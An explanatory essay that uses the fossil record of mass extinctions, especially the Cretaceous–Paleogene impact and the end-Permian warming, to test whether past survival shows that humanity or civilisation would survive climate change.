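# Mass Extinctions, Human Resilience and the Risk of Climate-Driven Collapse

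## The question, the terms and the argument from past survival

A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of the world's species in a geologically short time, by convention more than 75% of them within about two million years. Five stand out since complex animals spread through the oceans more than 500 million years ago, and palaeontologists call them the Big Five. Their causes include an asteroid impact, volcanic eruptions that buried whole regions in lava, and abrupt changes in climate. Some life survived each one, including the animals from which humans descend.

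Both sides of a dispute about global warming now cite that record. Some writers on catastrophic risk infer from it that climate change is very unlikely to end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation, since creatures with no tools or forethought survived far worse. Others take the record as a warning because they find that climate change played a part in all five events. Both inferences depend on the meaning of "survive", which covers several quite different outcomes.

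### Four outcomes and their definitions

Survival of life is the easiest condition to meet, since it requires only that some organisms remain, even if they are just bacteria and worms. Survival of the human species requires enough people to keep having children. Survival of organised societies requires much more, because states, cities, trade and large-scale farming must keep working. Recovery after a collapse is a separate matter, because the descendants of a broken society may or may not rebuild it. Fossils mostly provide evidence about lineage survival, which means that at least one species of a larger group, such as mammals, persists even if most of the group's species and individuals die.

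*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on worst-case warming, proposes working definitions for the human outcomes. It defines societal collapse as significant political fragmentation or state failure, together with a relatively rapid and lasting loss of capital and of the system's identity. Mass death may follow, but the definition does not require it. A global catastrophe is the loss of 25% of the world's people, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, over years or decades. A lower tier, "decimation", is set at 10%. Kemp and colleagues call both thresholds partly arbitrary and offer them as rules of thumb. They meant 10% to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25% to mark one without.

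"Existential" is the most contested of the terms. Philosophers commonly define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise achieve. A collapse that kills billions but ends in recovery would therefore fall outside the definition. Kemp and colleagues give a similar definition but set it aside as too ambiguous for scientific work, because applying it requires first deciding what humanity's long-term potential is. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, objects in Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?* that people who survive in a much diminished state still exist. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, recommend naming what is at risk each time, so that "extinction risk" refers to humanity and "collapse risk" to global industrial society.

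Evidence that humans would avoid extinction is compatible with almost any death toll short of everyone. If a disaster killed 99.999% of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, about 82,000 would remain. The species would survive if they lived in groups large enough to find food and partners, but civilisation would not, because 82,000 people scattered over the continents could not run a power grid, a fertiliser industry or a modern state. The threshold for a global catastrophe is far lower, at about 2 billion deaths, which would leave more than 6 billion people alive.

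### How palaeontologists count extinctions

Palaeontologists estimate extinction losses from an incomplete record of fossils, mostly of sea animals with shells or other hard parts. They usually count genera (groups of closely related species) or families (groups of genera), because these are easier to identify than species and less likely to be missing from the rocks. A genus that loses nine of its ten species still counts as a survivor, so the percentage of genera lost is lower than the percentage of species lost. In the end-Ordovician extinction, about 45% of genera disappeared, which corresponds to roughly 71% of species. The conversion depends on assumptions about how species were distributed among genera and which species died.

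Extinction counts don't measure how many individuals died. A species that lost 99.999% of its members and then recovered would look much the same in the fossil record as one whose population had stayed stable. A loss on that scale would reduce humanity to 82,000 people, but a future palaeontologist would still count it as a surviving species.

Long time bins can also inflate estimates of how many genera a mass extinction killed. Researchers divide the past into bins, often several million years long, and count the genera that appear in one bin and never again. Some of those genera would have died out anyway at the ordinary background rate, but a long bin counts them with the genera lost in the mass extinction. In 2016 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley tried to subtract this background. He estimated that the first pulse of the Late Devonian extinction killed 16–20% of marine genera, compared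 with 35–40% in earlier counts.

The fossil record also has gaps. The last fossil of a species almost always predates its last living member, so a sudden die-off can look like a slow decline. This is called the Signor–Lipps effect. Land animals fossilise less reliably than sea animals, some periods left more rock to search than others, and microbes barely appear in the record. Palaeontologists correct for uneven sampling by comparing samples of equal completeness, but the rankings vary with the correction used.

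The list of the Big Five comes from a 1982 paper in which David Raup and Jack Sepkoski identified five peaks in the extinction of marine families. Four were statistically significant, but the Devonian peak was spread over a long period and was not. Later work with finer data found as many as 18 mass extinctions, and no measure clearly separates the original five from the rest. In the table below, a large igneous province is a vast body of volcanic rock left by eruptions that also released large amounts of carbon dioxide and other gases.

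| Event | Million years ago | Species lost | Marine genera lost (range of estimates) | Leading causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 445–444 | About 71% | 42–57% | Cooling and glaciation, then a thaw; some researchers argue for volcanic warming and loss of oxygen |
| Late Devonian | 372 and 359 | At least 70% over both pulses | 16–40% in the first pulse | Loss of oxygen in the oceans, perhaps from nutrients washed off the land, volcanism and climate change |
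| End-Permian | 252 | About 81% in the sea | 56–83% | Siberian large igneous province: warming, loss of oxygen, acidification |
| End-Triassic | 201 | 70–75% | 37–73% | Central Atlantic large igneous province: warming and other effects of volcanic gases |
| Cretaceous–Paleogene | 66 | About 75% | 38–47% | Asteroid impact: darkness and cold; eruptions in India may have contributed |

On these figures, several of the five mass extinctions only approach the 75% threshold that supposedly defines them, which suggests that the threshold is approximate. This uncertainty does not change the fact on which the dispute rests, that most species died and some lineages survived.

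### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument from past survival runs like this:

1. Life, including the ancestors of humans, survived shocks worse than the warming now in prospect.
2. Humans are more adaptable than most of the organisms that survived.
3. So climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction.
4. So climate change is very unlikely to cause a permanent collapse of civilisation.

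Halstead comes close to accepting the whole argument from past survival in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a 2022 report on how much warming matters for the very long-term future. He points out that the Earth has several times been more than 17 °C hotter without runaway feedbacks that killed all life, and that hot periods and rapid warmings have not coincided with ecological disaster since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago. He concedes that they did before the Cretaceous, and considers the theory that the world's geography and ecology then made it unusually fragile. He concludes that the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change is extremely small.

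Halstead's case that civilisation is unlikely to collapse, though, rests largely on studies of crops, economies and war, rather than on inferring the fourth step directly from the third, so it should be judged mainly on those studies. He also grants that extreme warming would make it harder to recover from a collapse with another cause, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), likewise conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Beard and Kemp object to how such writers assess the wider risk. They say that Ord asks instead whether warming could make the Earth uninhabitable, and that MacAskill asks whether it could make agriculture impossible rather than whether it could cause civilisation to collapse. The objection is stronger against MacAskill, because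 a society can collapse while farming is still possible, whereas extinction from heat alone is hard to picture if the Earth stays habitable.

The claim about human adaptability is fairly strong when applied to the species as a whole. People live in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, and they can learn about a threat and respond to it. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill nearly everyone in all those places, or leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

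It is much less clear whether the claim carries over to civilisation. In the Gizmodo piece, Baum notes that humans have existed for about 200,000 years and civilisation for 10,000 to 12,000. Agriculture began independently in at least five or six places, all within the Holocene, the warm and stable period since the last ice age. Baum offers the theory that people had long been capable of civilisation but needed a steady climate to develop it. If so, the human record before the Holocene shows how small bands of foragers fared, but it is almost no guide to how billions of people who depend on harvests and trade would. However, a society with irrigation and plant breeding may tolerate climate swings that the first farmers could not.

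The climatologist Michael Mann, answering the same question for Gizmodo, departs from the argument at that point. He thinks extinction is very unlikely in all but the most severe scenarios, but finds a collapse of civilisation "easy to envision". This does not strictly contradict the fourth step, which concerns permanent collapse, because someone could expect a collapse and also expect the survivors to rebuild. But the argument then needs a further premise, that survivors given enough time do rebuild, and neither fossils nor the mere existence of survivors can establish it.

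### The same record as a warning

Kemp and colleagues begin by noting that climate change played a role in each of the five mass extinctions and in the collapse or transformation of numerous past societies. They add that people are now releasing carbon at a rate without geological precedent, and that by 2100 the total may pass thresholds that triggered earlier mass extinctions. In the worst scenarios, temperatures by the 22nd century would match those of the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago. They also emphasize the Holocene stability that concerns Baum, noting that human population has long been densest where the average annual temperature is around 13 °C. Warming could also trigger other disasters, through conflict or food supply failures that spread between countries, and make it harder to recover from them.

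The appeal to the five extinctions is weaker than it looks. It shows that climate change accompanied mass extinctions, but judging the present risk requires knowing how often climate change brought a mass extinction, which means also counting the warmings that killed little. Halstead's observation about the past 145 million years is directly relevant here. The role of climate also differed from case to case, with cooling prominent in the Ordovician and sudden darkness after the asteroid. The points about speed and about societies' dependence on a narrow range of climates do not share this weakness and are the stronger part of the case.

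Kemp and colleagues call the possibility of worldwide collapse or eventual extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic", but they do not argue that extinction is probable. They disagree with writers like Halstead partly over method. They hold that no one can objectively assign probabilities to such outcomes, and that uncertainty is a reason for precaution. Halstead builds numerical models anyway, arguing that this reveals where people disagree, but admits that numbers can make guesses look more precise than they are.

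### Present and projected warming

Long-term warming is about 1.4 °C above the pre-industrial average, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026), which describes a September report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The world will probably pass 1.5 °C within a few years. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the agency's annual assessment from October, gives 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century as the lowest peak still attainable if warming is to return to 1.5 °C. That would require emission cuts of 45% by 2035. Current national pledges would deliver 11–15% if governments kept them in full.

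Projections of warming by 2100 are fairly close to one another. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, projects 2.7 °C on current policies (2.2 to 3.4 °C). Warming would be 2.6 °C (2.1 to 3.2) if governments met their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 2.1 °C (1.7 to 2.6) if they also met their binding long-term targets. In the most optimistic scenario, governments keep every promise they have announced and warming is 1.9 °C (1.5 to 2.4). UNEP's October projections, as reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), are 2.8 °C on current policies and 2.6 °C if the latest pledges are fulfilled. A year earlier, UNEP (2025) also projected 2.8 °C on current policies, but only 2.3–2.5 °C if pledges were fulfilled.

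These numbers replace those in the works that framed the debate, though the central estimate has hardly changed in four years. In 2022 Halstead took 2.7 °C as the most likely outcome, with about a 5% chance of 4 °C, and Kemp and colleagues cited a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C.

The upper ends of the ranges matter more to this dispute than the centres. Kemp and colleagues define extreme climate change as 3 °C or more by 2100, partly because the effects become far more uncertain beyond that point, and Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies extends past it. The central estimates may also be too low. A team at ETH Zurich tested climate models against recent trends in temperature and the Earth's energy balance, and found that the best performers project about 25% more warming for the same emissions. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* calculates that 2.6 °C would then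 become 3.25 °C. The warming also has no natural end in 2100, because carbon dioxide takes hundreds of thousands of years to fall back to natural levels unless people remove it.

All of this is still far below the 17 °C of the hottest past climates, which is enough to answer whether life will survive. Temperature alone is a much weaker guide to how societies will fare. Beard and Kemp think that 3 °C could be entirely manageable in a world with adaptive technology, trusted institutions and close cooperation between states, but catastrophic in one divided by conflict and inequality.

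## The Cretaceous–Paleogene extinction: what died, what lived and why

The last of the Big Five is a natural first test of the argument from past survival, because mammals, including the ancestors of humans, survived it while all dinosaurs except birds died out. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid 10–15 km across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula and left the Chicxulub crater, which is about 200 km wide. A thin layer of clay in rocks around the world marks the impact. The clay is rich in iridium, a metal scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. About three quarters of the species alive just before the impact died out.

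### The first hours

The impact threw molten and powdered rock above the atmosphere. Within hours, much of it fell back over the planet, heating the air. Researchers disagree about how hot the ground became. Some think the heat killed exposed animals and set forests alight on several continents, while others think the falling debris shielded the ground from much of it.

The damage nearer the crater is less doubtful. Greshko (2020), in *Volcanoes may have helped life bounce back after dinosaur-killing asteroid strike*, describes massive tsunamis, and wildfires that raged for hundreds of miles. The boundary clay contains soot worldwide, but some of it may have come from the rock that the asteroid hit, so it does not prove that fires were global. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* attributes the soot that reached the stratosphere to that rock, not to wildfires. Particles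 can stay for years in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.

### Darkness and cold

The impact winter followed, bringing months to years of darkness and cold. Soot, rock dust and droplets formed from sulphur gases all blocked sunlight. Researchers still argue over which of them mattered most, and estimates of how cold and dark the world became depend on the answer.

Chiarenza, Farnsworth and colleagues (2020), in *Asteroid impact, not volcanism, caused the end-Cretaceous dinosaur extinction*, tested how much cooling the dinosaurs could have survived. They ran a model of the atmosphere and ocean with the geography of the time, then used fossil sites to estimate which climates suited nine groups of dinosaurs. In one set of runs, they reduced sunlight by a fixed percentage. A 5% reduction cooled the land by 9.7 °C and left some habitat in the tropics. A 10% reduction left only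 0.4% of the original habitat, even by the loosest standard, and a 15% reduction left none.

In a more realistic set of runs, they gave the atmosphere a burst of particles with a hundred times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, which cooled the planet by about half a degree. The global average air temperature fell from 18.6 °C to −17.9 °C in the three coldest years, and rainfall over land fell by more than 85%. The climate took about 30 years to recover. The sea surface cooled by nearly 20 °C, but the temperature 666 metres down hardly changed, which fits the fossil evidence that the marine extinctions were concentrated in shallow water.

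Darkness after the impact may have killed more animals than the cold did, because nearly every food chain on land and in the sunlit sea starts with photosynthesis. In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023) measured dust grains in a boundary deposit in North Dakota and found more very fine grains, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, than earlier work had assumed. Such fine dust falls slowly. In their simulation it stayed aloft for 15 years, lowered the average surface temperature by as much as 15 °C and stopped photosynthesis for almost two years. The geophysicist Sean Gulick, who was not involved in the study, told AFP (2023) that it was not the definitive answer to what drove the impact winter.

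Others doubt that it became so dark. In simulations by Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (*Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, 2016), soot from oil-rich rock severely cooled the middle and high latitudes and brought drought and milder cooling nearer the equator, but the sky did not go black. If they are right, plants could have kept growing in some places, and the survivors faced less harsh conditions than Senel's results imply.

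*Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025) compared earlier estimates of the sulphur release and the cooling that teams including Pierazzo and colleagues (2003), Brugger and colleagues (2017) and Tabor and colleagues (2020) had derived from them. The table shows those results beside the ones above.

| Simulation | What blocked the sunlight | Global cooling | Timing |
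|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzo and colleagues | Sulphur, from a 1998 estimate | 2–8 °C | Effects lasted up to a decade |
| Brugger and colleagues | Sulphur, from a 1998 estimate | 27–30 °C | Coldest after 3 years, normal after about 30 |
| Tabor and colleagues | 325 billion tonnes of sulphur, with soot and dust | 14 °C | First 4 years |
| Senel and colleagues | Fine dust alone | Up to 15 °C | Dust aloft for 15 years, no photosynthesis for almost 2 |
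| Senel and colleagues | 325 billion tonnes of sulphur, with soot and dust | 24 °C | First 1.5 years |
| Chiarenza and colleagues | Particles and ash, 100 times Pinatubo | About 36 °C | Normal after about 30 years |

Pierazzo's and Brugger's teams drew on the same estimate of sulphur but found very different amounts of cooling, so the choice of climate model seems to matter at least as much as the amount of sulphur. This spread complicates the claim that the impact was a far worse shock than global warming. At the low end, the temperature change alone is comparable in size to extreme warming, although the cooling happened within a few years.

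### The sulphur revision and the warming that followed

Until 2025 the most widely trusted estimate of the sulphur release, 325 billion tonnes, give or take 130 billion, came from a computer model of the impact. Rodiouchkina and colleagues measured the sulphur that fell back to Earth. The sulphur-bearing rock under Yucatán has a characteristic ratio of heavy to light sulphur atoms, so they could recognise its sulphur in sediments elsewhere. At five North American sites that were on land at the time, they subtracted the sulphur already present, added up the rest and scaled it to the area of the globe. The sites gave totals between 48 and 104 billion tonnes. The average was about a fifth of the earlier estimate, at 67 billion tonnes, give or take 39 billion.

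The new method has weaknesses too. All five sites are on one continent, 3,000 to 4,300 km from the crater, and the calculation assumes that sulphur fell evenly over the whole planet. Bacteria could have altered the chemical signal, though the five results would then probably be more scattered than they are. There are also other reasons to think the old figure was too high. A core drilled from the crater in 2016 contained almost none of the sulphur-bearing minerals gypsum and anhydrite. Rodiouchkina and colleagues take this as a sign that these minerals were patchier than modellers had assumed. Some of the vaporised sulphur probably also recombined with lime before it could spread.

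They infer a milder winter and a "survival window" for many species, but they did not simulate the climate to find out how much milder. The winter may have been only modestly milder. In Pierazzo's simulation the cooling levelled off above roughly 30 billion tonnes of sulphur, which is near the bottom of the new range, so cutting the sulphur by four fifths would reduce the cooling by a much smaller fraction. Less sulphur would also do little to shorten the darkness if dust was its main cause.

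As the particles settled, the climate began to warm gradually and kept warming for tens of thousands of years, because the impact had released carbon dioxide from limestone. Greshko also describes work by the palaeontologist Pincelli Hull and her colleagues indicating that the oceans acidified rapidly after the impact, probably because of acid rain.

Asteroids of the same size can have different effects depending on where and when they hit. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* gives a low probability of mass extinction, because the outcome depended on the rock at the point of impact. The climate before the impact also matters. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* models a release of 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which contains about 100 billion tonnes of sulphur. In the model, the planet froze over when the starting climate was that of the last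 ice age, but not when it was pre-industrial or hot and Cretaceous-like.

### The dispute over volcanoes in India

Around the same time, volcanoes in what is now India were building the Deccan Traps, a large igneous province. They erupted more than a million cubic kilometres of magma over about 710,000 years. Their sulphur could cool the climate for a few years at a time, while their carbon dioxide warmed it for much longer. If that warming caused a large share of the extinctions, the event would be direct evidence about the dangers of warming as well as of sudden cold. The geologist Kunio Kaiho told Eos that all five major mass extinctions coincided with large eruptions, and that researchers want to know whether this one is the exception.

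Chiarenza and colleagues conclude that the asteroid impact, rather than volcanic eruptions, killed off the dinosaurs. In their simulations, some dinosaur habitat remained near the equator even when sunlight was constantly dimmed by 5%, which they consider too severe for eruptions. Adding carbon dioxide warmed the land by 4.7 to 8.75 °C and expanded the habitat. When they combined the eruptions with the impact, the coldest years averaged −12.9 °C, compared with −17.9 °C for the impact alone, and recovery came about ten years sooner. They also point to dinosaur fossils between the lava flows in India, which mean that dinosaurs survived earlier eruptions nearby.

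Evidence from Antarctica suggests that both Deccan volcanism and the meteorite impact contributed to the extinction there. Petersen, Dutton and Lohmann (2016), in *End-Cretaceous extinction in Antarctica linked to both Deccan volcanism and meteorite impact*, estimated past temperatures from the chemistry of fossil shells from Seymour Island. They found a warming of 7.8 ± 3.3 °C when the Deccan eruptions began, and a smaller one at the time of the impact. Species there died out in two pulses that match the two warmings.

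These results do not flatly contradict each other, because the habitat model covers only the climate that dinosaurs could tolerate, not ocean chemistry or the animals that Petersen and colleagues studied. Their record also comes from a single place, where melting ice may have amplified the warming. Hull's group found that global temperature rose and fell by only about 2 °C in the 300,000 years before the impact, and that ocean acidity was stable for the last 100,000 of those years. Two attempts to date the largest pulse of eruptions disagree on whether it came before or after the impact. The evidence that the impact was the main cause is strong, but volcanic warming may well have caused some earlier losses, particularly in polar seas.

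### Who died and who lived

Mammals fared badly in the extinction, despite their later success. *Severe extinction and rapid recovery of mammals across the Cretaceous-Palaeogene boundary* (Longrich, Scriberas and Wills, 2016) compiled the fossil mammals of western North America from two million years before the impact to 300,000 years after it. Of 59 species, four survived, a loss of 93%, and 86% of genera died out. Earlier estimates of the loss were lower because rare species were more likely to die out and less likely to be found as fossils. According to the University of Bath's account of the work (2016), mammals suffered more than lizards, turtles or crocodilians, and became dominant because of how well they adapted afterwards.

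Western North America was fairly close to the crater, and other regions may have been less affected. *The origin and early evolution of metatherian mammals* reports that the number of species of marsupials and their extinct relatives fell by 66% in North America, to eight, but rose to 15 in South America. Some of that rise may reflect a better fossil record after the boundary than before it.

Some groups that later flourished survived the extinction in only a few lineages. Halliday, Upchurch and Goswami (2016), in *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates*, reconstruct fewer than ten surviving lineages of placental mammals, the group that now includes humans, whales and mice. *Evolution and dispersal of snakes across the Cretaceous-Paleogene mass extinction* estimates that all living snakes may descend from as few as six surviving lineages.

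Palaeontologists call this unevenness extinction selectivity, and its clearest pattern on land was by body size. A common rule of thumb is that almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kg survived, and *Ecological Interactions in Dinosaur Communities* puts the limit at 20–25 kg. Bravo, Pol and colleagues (2025), in *A new notosuchian crocodyliform from the Early Palaeocene of Patagonia*, cite a lower limit of 5–10 kg, and the University of Bath describes the largest survivors on land as no bigger than a cat. Size also mattered among foraminifera, mostly marine single-celled organisms that build shells. *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions* reports that the median genus that died out was 3.89 times the size of the median survivor.

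Large crocodilians and turtles survived, but mostly in water. Bravo and colleagues report what may be the first large exception on land, a crocodile relative from Patagonia that weighed about 300 kg and lived more than two million years after the impact. From its family tree, they infer that the ancestor that crossed the boundary weighed between 332 and 443 kg, and they suggest that conditions were milder in the Southern Hemisphere. But nobody has found a fossil of that ancestor, and the only Cretaceous relative firmly placed in the tree weighed about 9 kg. They acknowledge that the ancestor may have been small or fed in rivers, but think a large land animal is more likely.

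### Why some lineages came through

Size probably mattered because small animals need less food each day. They also usually breed sooner, so land that could not feed one large dinosaur might support a whole population of shrew-sized mammals. *Ecological Interactions in Dinosaur Communities* adds that the dinosaurs could not recover partly because they had few small species. Mammals had many, from which larger forms could later evolve.

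With photosynthesis halted or much reduced, the main food was whatever had already died. Fungi, insects and worms can live on rotting wood, leaves and carcasses after plants stop growing, and small mammals and birds can eat the insects and worms. Chin, Pearson and Ekdale (2013), in *Fossil Worm Burrows Reveal Very Early Terrestrial Animal Activity*, found networks of burrows in North Dakota about 6 cm above the boundary clay. From the rates at which sediment and coal build up, they estimated that the burrowers, probably earthworms, were active between 650 and 4,300 years after the impact. This is too late to prove what animals ate during the impact winter, but it suggests that animals feeding on dead matter were thriving soon afterwards, as the hypothesis predicts.

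Freshwater animals had access to similar food, since rivers and streams carry dead matter in from the land. Water also cools more slowly than air, and a crocodilian can go for months without eating. Burrows could shelter animals from the heat of the first hours and the cold that followed. Chiarenza and colleagues propose that deep valleys, coasts and the tropics were also refugia, where conditions stayed mild enough for some organisms to survive. Plants could survive as seeds, spores or roots, and buried seeds may also have fed some birds and mammals.

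Some survivors do not fit the list. *Ecological selectivity and the evolution of mammalian substrate preference* finds that most mammals that survived lived at least partly on the ground, as one would expect after forests collapsed. But some members of the wider group that includes primates seem to have stayed in the trees, so humans' ancestors may have been among the exceptions.

In *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact*, Brownstein, Domínguez-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) used DNA and fossils to date the family tree of these small, secretive reptiles. They conclude that at least two lineages survived around the Gulf of Mexico, near the impact, although the animals probably had small ranges and only one or two young at a time. Small ranges usually make extinction more likely; in Longrich's data, widespread, common mammals tended to survive.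 The estimate of litter size is based on living species and is very imprecise, with a statistical range from below zero to nearly seven. The lizards' small bodies and slow metabolisms would have helped them go without food, but Brownstein and colleagues allow that chance may also have played a part.

The season of the impact was also a matter of chance, and it may have influenced which species survived. *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring* examines growth patterns in the bones of fish that died on the day of the impact and concludes that it was spring in the Northern Hemisphere. Many northern animals would have been breeding or feeding young, while southern ones were preparing for winter.

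### Recovery, from decades to a million years

Life took much longer to recover than the climate. In many places ferns, which spread by windblown spores, were the first plants to dominate the bare ground. Palaeontologists call the resulting jump in fossil spores the fern spike. At one North Dakota site described by Chin and colleagues, fern spores reached 88% of the plant remains counted 2 cm above the clay, but only 38% at 14 cm. At the sedimentation rates they use, those 14 cm took up to about 2,000 years to build up. A neighbouring section has no such early spike, so the new vegetation was patchy.

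Some sea life returned surprisingly fast. Rich communities were living in the impact crater within 30,000 years, and estimates for the recovery of the marine environment range from a few thousand years to about a million. The plankton whose shells form chalk recovered more slowly than life in the crater, and a limited group of survivors dominated their populations for several hundred thousand years.

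One of the most detailed land records of life after the impact comes from Corral Bluffs in Colorado, where a team led by the palaeontologist Tyler Lyson found plant and animal fossils. According to Greshko, ecosystems there had few kinds of life for 100,000 years, then mammals and plants diversified in bursts that coincide with mild warming. Mammals of about 50 kg appeared only after some 700,000 years. Given that growth, Bravo's crocodile relative could plausibly have had a small ancestor, since its lineage had more than two million years to grow.

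Longrich and colleagues found that the number of mammal species in any one place had returned to its pre-extinction level within 300,000 years, while the number across the region had doubled because different places now had different species. Halliday and colleagues calculate that placental mammals and their close relatives changed shape about three times as fast in the five million years after the extinction as before it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from North America, but *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Tseng, Li and Ting, 2026) extends the study of recovering mammals to southern China.

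Palaeontologists call it a recovery when new species replace the lost ones. The extinct species do not return, so this kind of recovery has almost nothing in common with survivors rebuilding a society.

### How far the analogy reaches

Humanity's lineage survived because a few species of small mammal left descendants. Any single species was far less likely to survive. If every North American mammal species had faced the same risk, each would have had about a 7% chance. The survival of humanity's ancestors doesn't by itself show that the odds were good, because humans would not exist if those ancestors had died out. But humans differ from a typical species in that they live on every continent and number in the billions, and the mammals that survived tended to be widespread and common.

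On body size alone, however, humans belong with the animals that died, because an adult weighs more than twice the 25 kg limit and many times the stricter ones. This is a serious objection to inferring that people would survive because small mammals did. It does not show that people would die, because size was probably a proxy for how much food an animal needed, how fast it could breed and where it could hide. Humans can meet some of those needs in ways that no dinosaur could, by storing grain, heating buildings, catching fish and trading with places that still have food.

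Those advantages depend on cooperation, though, and trade helps less when harvests fail everywhere at once. The fossils include no animal that farmed or traded, so researchers have to use models of food supply to estimate whether people could feed themselves through a year or two of such darkness.

More importantly, surviving the impact does not show that a species could survive modern warming, because the warming will last much longer. Most of the simulations show average temperatures falling by 14 °C or more within a few years of the impact, and some show photosynthesis stopping. Current policies are projected to cause about 2.7 °C of warming by 2100, with no loss of sunlight. The impact was faster and more severe, but the cold lasted for decades, while warming from carbon dioxide lasts for many thousands of years. A burrow, a store of fat or a seed bank can carry a population through a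 short emergency, but it helps little in a climate that stays too hot, where a species has to move or adapt.

The survivors and their descendants also lived through the long warming that the impact caused, which provides some evidence about the effects of warming. In simulations by Chiarenza and colleagues, extra carbon dioxide even improved the climate for dinosaurs. But the late Cretaceous world was already hot, with an average temperature of about 19 °C, roughly 4 to 5 °C above the pre-industrial level. Its animals were adapted to those conditions, so their tolerance is a poor guide to that of modern species and crops. Episodes in which warming was the main shock, including the end-Permian extinction, are a more direct test.

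## Past episodes of rapid warming, with and without mass extinction

About 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, volcanic eruptions in what is now Siberia caused the largest extinction in the fossil record. The lava formed the Siberian Traps, and magma that stayed underground heated limestone and other carbon-bearing rocks, releasing more carbon. Halstead estimates the total release at 30–40 trillion tonnes of carbon. Carbon dioxide rose to around 3,000 parts per million, more than ten times its level just before the Industrial Revolution.

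During the end-Permian extinction, tropical seas warmed from 21 to 36 °C in China and from 25 to 35 °C in Iran, where the rise took at most about 37,000 years, according to Bagherpour, Ardakani and colleagues (2026) in *Habitability at the edge of the redox boundary*. Estimates of the share of marine species lost range from 81% to 96%, with the higher figure from the University of Washington's *Biggest extinction in Earth's history caused by global warming* (2018). On land, 89% of tetrapod (four-limbed vertebrate) genera disappeared, according to Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse*. The event was also the only known mass extinction of insects.

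In South China, where geologists know the rocks best, the marine losses came in two pulses. Wignall and Bond (2023) report in *The great catastrophe* that the first killed about 60% of species, perhaps in as little as 1,000 years. The second, about 55,000 years later, killed about 70% of the species then alive, including some that had appeared since the first.

### How the eruptions killed

Heat is the simplest of the proposed causes. Benton (2018) notes in *Hyperthermal-driven mass extinctions* that most plants and animals suffer major damage at 35–40 °C. The sea off South China reached about 40 °C early in the Triassic, the period that followed, and for five million years it never fell below 32 °C. Equatorial seas today average about 28 °C. Surviving foraminifera moved into deeper water and some equatorial animals moved towards the poles, which is consistent with lethal heat at the surface.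 It is less clear how much the sea had warmed by the first pulse of extinction. Fossil teeth of conodonts, small eel-like animals, indicate only a few degrees of warming by then, but the shells of ostracods, tiny crustaceans, indicate about 10 °C. Wignall and Bond call the difference unresolved.

Warming also deprives the sea of oxygen, because warm water holds less of it and a warm, light surface layer mixes less with the water below, so less oxygen reaches the depths. Animals also need more oxygen as they warm up. The evidence for this oxygen loss is strong. Rocks from shallow seas and the deep ocean floor contain fine layers of mud undisturbed by burrowing animals, and uranium in limestone changed at both pulses as it would if oxygen loss were spreading. *Respiratory protein-driven selectivity during the Permian-Triassic mass extinction* reports that animals whose blood carried oxygen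 on the proteins haemoglobin or haemocyanin survived better than animals with less effective systems, even after allowing for geographic range and the minerals in their skeletons.

*Thermal and nutrient stress drove Permian–Triassic shallow marine extinctions* compares fossil diversity with many chemical records from a quarry at Meishan in China. The losses in shallow water tracked the temperature and nutrient records most closely, but those records rise and fall together, so the effects of temperature and nutrients are hard to separate.

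Carbon dioxide acidifies seawater, which makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons and shells. Wignall and Bond find no compelling evidence that this contributed to the main extinction. The chemical traces of past acidity are inconsistent, limestone was still forming soon after the first pulse, and large fossil databases do not show that thick-shelled animals fared worst. Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026), in *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, nevertheless count acidification as part of a "deadly trio", along with warming and oxygen loss, that recurs in extinctions throughout the fossil record. A carbon release this large almost certainly changed ocean chemistry for a time, so the disagreement is mainly about how much acidification contributed to the extinction.

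The eruptions also spread mercury and other toxic metals, but it is debatable whether these reached concentrations high enough to cause extinctions. Sulphur dioxide would have brought acid rain and short cold spells. Wignall and Bond consider a volcanic winter an unlikely cause of the marine losses, because the cold would have lasted decades at most and the evidence for rapid warming is overwhelming.

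Ozone damage is relevant mainly to the extinctions on land. The Siberian magma rose through beds of salt and released chlorine and bromine, which may have destroyed much of the ozone layer and exposed plants and animals to ultraviolet light. Halstead considers this the main cause of the losses on land and infers that carbon dioxide was probably not enough to cause them. If Halstead is right, the deaths of Permian land animals are a poor guide to the effects of burning fossil fuels.

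That inference now looks too strong. The geologist Paul Wignall, quoted by Halstead, notes that later large eruptions should also have released such gases, yet no comparable extinction on land followed them. Xu and colleagues argue that heat and drought were probably a primary cause, because plants and tetrapods disappeared mainly from low and middle latitudes. Benton combines the explanations, arguing that heat and drought shrank the habitable land while acid rain stripped away forests and soils. No one has yet determined how much of the extinction was due to carbon dioxide.

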